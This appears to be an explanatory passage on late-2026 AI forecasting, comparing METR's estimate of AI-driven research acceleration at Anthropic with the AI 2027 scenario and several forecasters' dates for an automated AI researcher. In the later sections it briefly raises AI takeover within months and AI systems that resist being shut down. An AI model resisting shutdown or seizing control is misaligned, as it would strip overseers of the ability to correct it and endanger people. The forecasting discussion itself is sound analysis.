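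To compare Anthropic with the fictional OpenBrain, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. A rough calculation gives the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, then AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times its old level. The next table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

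| Total acceleration | AI's share of the extra progress | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (AECI) | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.9 (AECI) | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 (a low figure METR found plausible) | 80% | 1.2 |
| 3 (a high figure METR found plausible) | 80% | 2.6 |

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt estimated a year earlier that such a speed-up would require engineers to work ten times faster, which is surprisingly close to what the Slack polls suggest. He had given a speed-up that large only about a 15% chance by the end of 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

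Lifland and colleagues wrote that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Five months after November 2026 is April 2027, which in the scenario is a month after OpenBrain builds its superhuman coder.

This comparison depends on how METR's estimate is converted, because the story's multipliers apply only to algorithms, while METR estimated the pace of progress as a whole. If algorithms provide half of all progress, which is the scenario's rule of thumb, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so it would pass 2.4 in late 2026, and the real world would be roughly on schedule. If algorithms provide only a quarter of progress, the same speed-up requires a multiplier of 3.8, close to the story's 4 for March 2027. The lead of 5 months is therefore far from certain, even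 if METR's numbers are exactly right.

The lead is also on only one measure. In August the authors had estimated that events as a whole were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, and METR's report doesn't change the grades for things like valuations or Chinese policy. AI could be behind the story on most counts but ahead on how much it speeds up research, which matters most for the timing of an intelligence explosion.

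The result was a bad failure for the AI Futures Model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive set, the August version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Someone who fully trusted the model should have doubted METR instead, because evidence with several plausible interpretations is rarely strong enough to overcome such a low probability. At 4%, the odds are 24 to 1 against, so METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely with the large speed-up as without it to bring the chance up to 50%.

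The forecasters chose not to rely heavily on the model. They looked for mistakes in its inputs and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

### The extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
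| Labour uplift | The speed-up that employees report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each further point on the index adds more uplift than the one before | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
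| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulated runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 count | February 2027 |
| The same, filtered twice | The runs must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The first method is probably the most useful, because it gives a date in 2027 by assuming only that progress continues at its recent pace, without further acceleration. The exact month depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

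The forecasters projected automation levels by extending Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI was doing. The company had reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though it had used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended the data in a similar way and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is weak evidence of how long the last 10% will take. Greenblatt had argued that the last few missing skills would be the hardest, and SAR requires all of them.

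The method based on ECI points gives two dates because nobody knows how much AI was already helping in late 2025. If it was hardly helping, all of the speed-up happened within a year, the trend is steep, and SAR arrives in July 2027. If it was helping as much as employees reported at the time, the growth has been slower, and SAR arrives in December.

In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in around a year, but only if there is a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that needs no additional hardware. Because the model assumes the very thing the sceptics doubt, it gives some indication of how fast an explosion would be, but not of whether one will happen.

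Filtering uses the AI Futures Model without repairing it. The forecasters kept its original ranges of inputs, ran it many times and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate, which left a small and unusual set. In the median remaining run, an AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, whereas Anthropic's staff described AI mainly as an assistant. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date became later, because many of the runs had reached 1.7 by growing faster than Anthropic apparently had. February 2027 is therefore the least convincing date in the table, since it rests on the runs of a failed model that happened to fit one new number.

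Most of the dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because several methods use METR's estimate, and the surveys and automation levels come from the same company. If Anthropic's benchmark scores exaggerate its progress, or if it has mostly been catching up with its rivals, most of these dates are too early.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought it "very unlikely" that any would undermine the main conclusions. A single bug in their 2025 model had made one of its dates nine months too early, which gives some reason for caution. An error of that size would move the forecast from July 2027 to April 2028, which is outside 2027 but still worryingly soon.

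All six authors expected SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, Lifland's median had been around 2030. Kokotajlo's forecast changed less, because he had already given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The six authors gave a TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so an author at the lower end still thought it probably would not arrive by then.

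They also thought the companies were not on track to align such a researcher, or make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If a company trained one soon, they thought China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Lifland wrote on social media that he feared humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. People immediately asked whether he meant extinction, AI systems that resist being shut down, or something more gradual.

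### Forecasts of other things

Some well-informed people read the same evidence and gave lower odds or forecast a different event. Mowshowitz put SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, gave three days of talks on the situation and an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. He warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's blog, and called for a pause until alignment and security had greatly improved.

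Two slower forecasts predate METR's report. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 but not the November update, gave his own view in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best humans without AI (SAR) | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
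| The same | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Alexander, by June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

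Mowshowitz disagreed with the AI Futures Project less than his "under 50%" may suggest. If nobody slowed development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He thought METR's report added little to what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying, and that anyone who changed their mind a lot should have done so months earlier. He also worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible. He wrote that a plan is bad if it assumes more time or if it fails when the crucial events take longer.

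Christiano's warning is about what AI systems might do once they are powerful enough, so whether it comes true depends on their goals and the defences against them as well as their abilities. Someone could expect SAR in 2027 and still think a takeover that year unlikely. Mowshowitz, for instance, called a loss of control during 2027 realistic but improbable.

Alexander's 25% by 2027 is not very far below the lowest figure his former co-authors gave for TED-AI, and his milestone is probably somewhat easier. He said he didn't know how quickly AI that improves AI would progress, and that a lack of computing power might make the process fizzle out. He gave only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge work within three years of being able to do 90% of it, and a 50% chance within ten.

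The experts' median of 2050 is 23 years later than the November forecast, but it is for a much harder milestone. An AI that excels at machine learning and is mediocre at law could be a SAR, but it would fail the institute's test, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 median also assumes that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that was 80%. Combining the two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

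These definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project thinks SAR would lead to TED-AI soon afterwards, because the automated researchers would work on whatever was missing. Most of the panel evidently didn't expect this to happen soon. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel also answered five months before METR's report, so its forecast can't count as a rejection of that evidence.

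### Sixteen minutes of real work

Ramez Naam made the most detailed case against the return to 2027, using AI companies' published data on their own work. In September OpenAI had released monthly figures on how often its AI agents completed research tasks of different lengths. Google followed with a similar chart, and OpenAI published a longer series in November. Naam calculated that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

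Forecasters had been using much longer horizons. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours. Among the models METR tested, the horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so people used the index to estimate horizons for newer models. Naam found that these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated that the original AI 2027 curve was too high by a factor of more than 100.

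Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers rather than specialists who know the code. Such a specialist can be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours may take an OpenAI engineer one. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. At the pace Kokotajlo assumed in April, AI would close the remaining gap in eight months.

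Naam's better argument is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the real horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 curve predicted. If that continues, no fixed correction will turn a benchmark score into a date, because each new model will improve real work less than its score implies. But the data cover only five months at one company, and staff may give better models harder and vaguer tasks.

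Naam's figures are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic. An AI that can reliably manage only 16 minutes of work could still speed up a laboratory considerably if researchers ran many copies and checked the results, and Anthropic's staff described AI's contribution as mostly assistance. The figures are more of a problem for the step from a faster laboratory to SAR, which must work without human help, because the AI Futures Project extrapolated the overall pace of research, while Naam measured the ability AI would need before a company could replace its researchers.

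METR had doubts about its own tests too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, and concluded that the abilities AI research requires were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Nikola Jurkovic, who had co-written the 2025 timelines supplement, contributed to the work. The natural alternative to such tests is company data of the kind Naam used. Naam called it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold its own data while saying that AI would soon double its pace of progress.

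### "After all"

"Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", an update from the AI Futures Project, makes its forecast on the condition that nobody deliberately slows development. The condition is missing from the title and appears in brackets in the third paragraph. Whether to slow down was under debate that autumn. Amodei had called on the industry to do so in September, and The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

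The authors were more confident of 2027 in November 2026 than when they published AI 2027, though "after all" also suggests that they had gone back to an old forecast. In April 2025 all of them had medians for the superhuman coder between 2028 and 2030. In November 2026 their expectations were close to the year in their title for the first time, because they thought a harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027, though only if development continued at full speed.

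In the story, though, AI becomes superintelligent by December 2027, whereas the authors now gave roughly even odds to the less capable TED-AI by then. The new title is defensible if "intelligence explosion" means the point at which AI takes over AI research, but readers who remember the plot of AI 2027 could easily take it to mean that the whole story was back on schedule.

Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened the message further on social media. Kokotajlo left out the condition and wrote that it seemed the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", though he added that the lead over the scenario depended on METR being right. Lifland named SAR and gave his old and new medians, which journalists had lacked in January, but he too omitted the condition. He also wrote that METR had estimated an acceleration of nearly 2 "due to AI", although METR had attributed only about 80% of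 it to AI.

In thezvi, Mowshowitz quoted the forecast with its condition and milestones, though he used the terms more loosely himself, describing SAR as a form of superintelligence. Naam wrote that the project's leaders were projecting a "singularity fairly soon", without mentioning a milestone, condition or year. This omission made little difference to his case because he was arguing against the general picture.

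The largest news outlets had mostly covered METR's report, before the forecast existed. The Associated Press published its story by Chan and Huamani on 5 November, and Infobae and The Indian Express published their own articles soon afterwards. Their headlines were about Anthropic's speed and did not mention 2027. Infobae stated the doubling as fact in its headline but gave METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and the doubts about the index in the article. The forecast seems to have spread mainly through newsletters and social media, and to have received far less newspaper coverage than the supposed delay in January.

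The mistaken 2034 date was still circulating, so a reader who compared Voss's October article with the new title could think that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast up by seven years in a few weeks.
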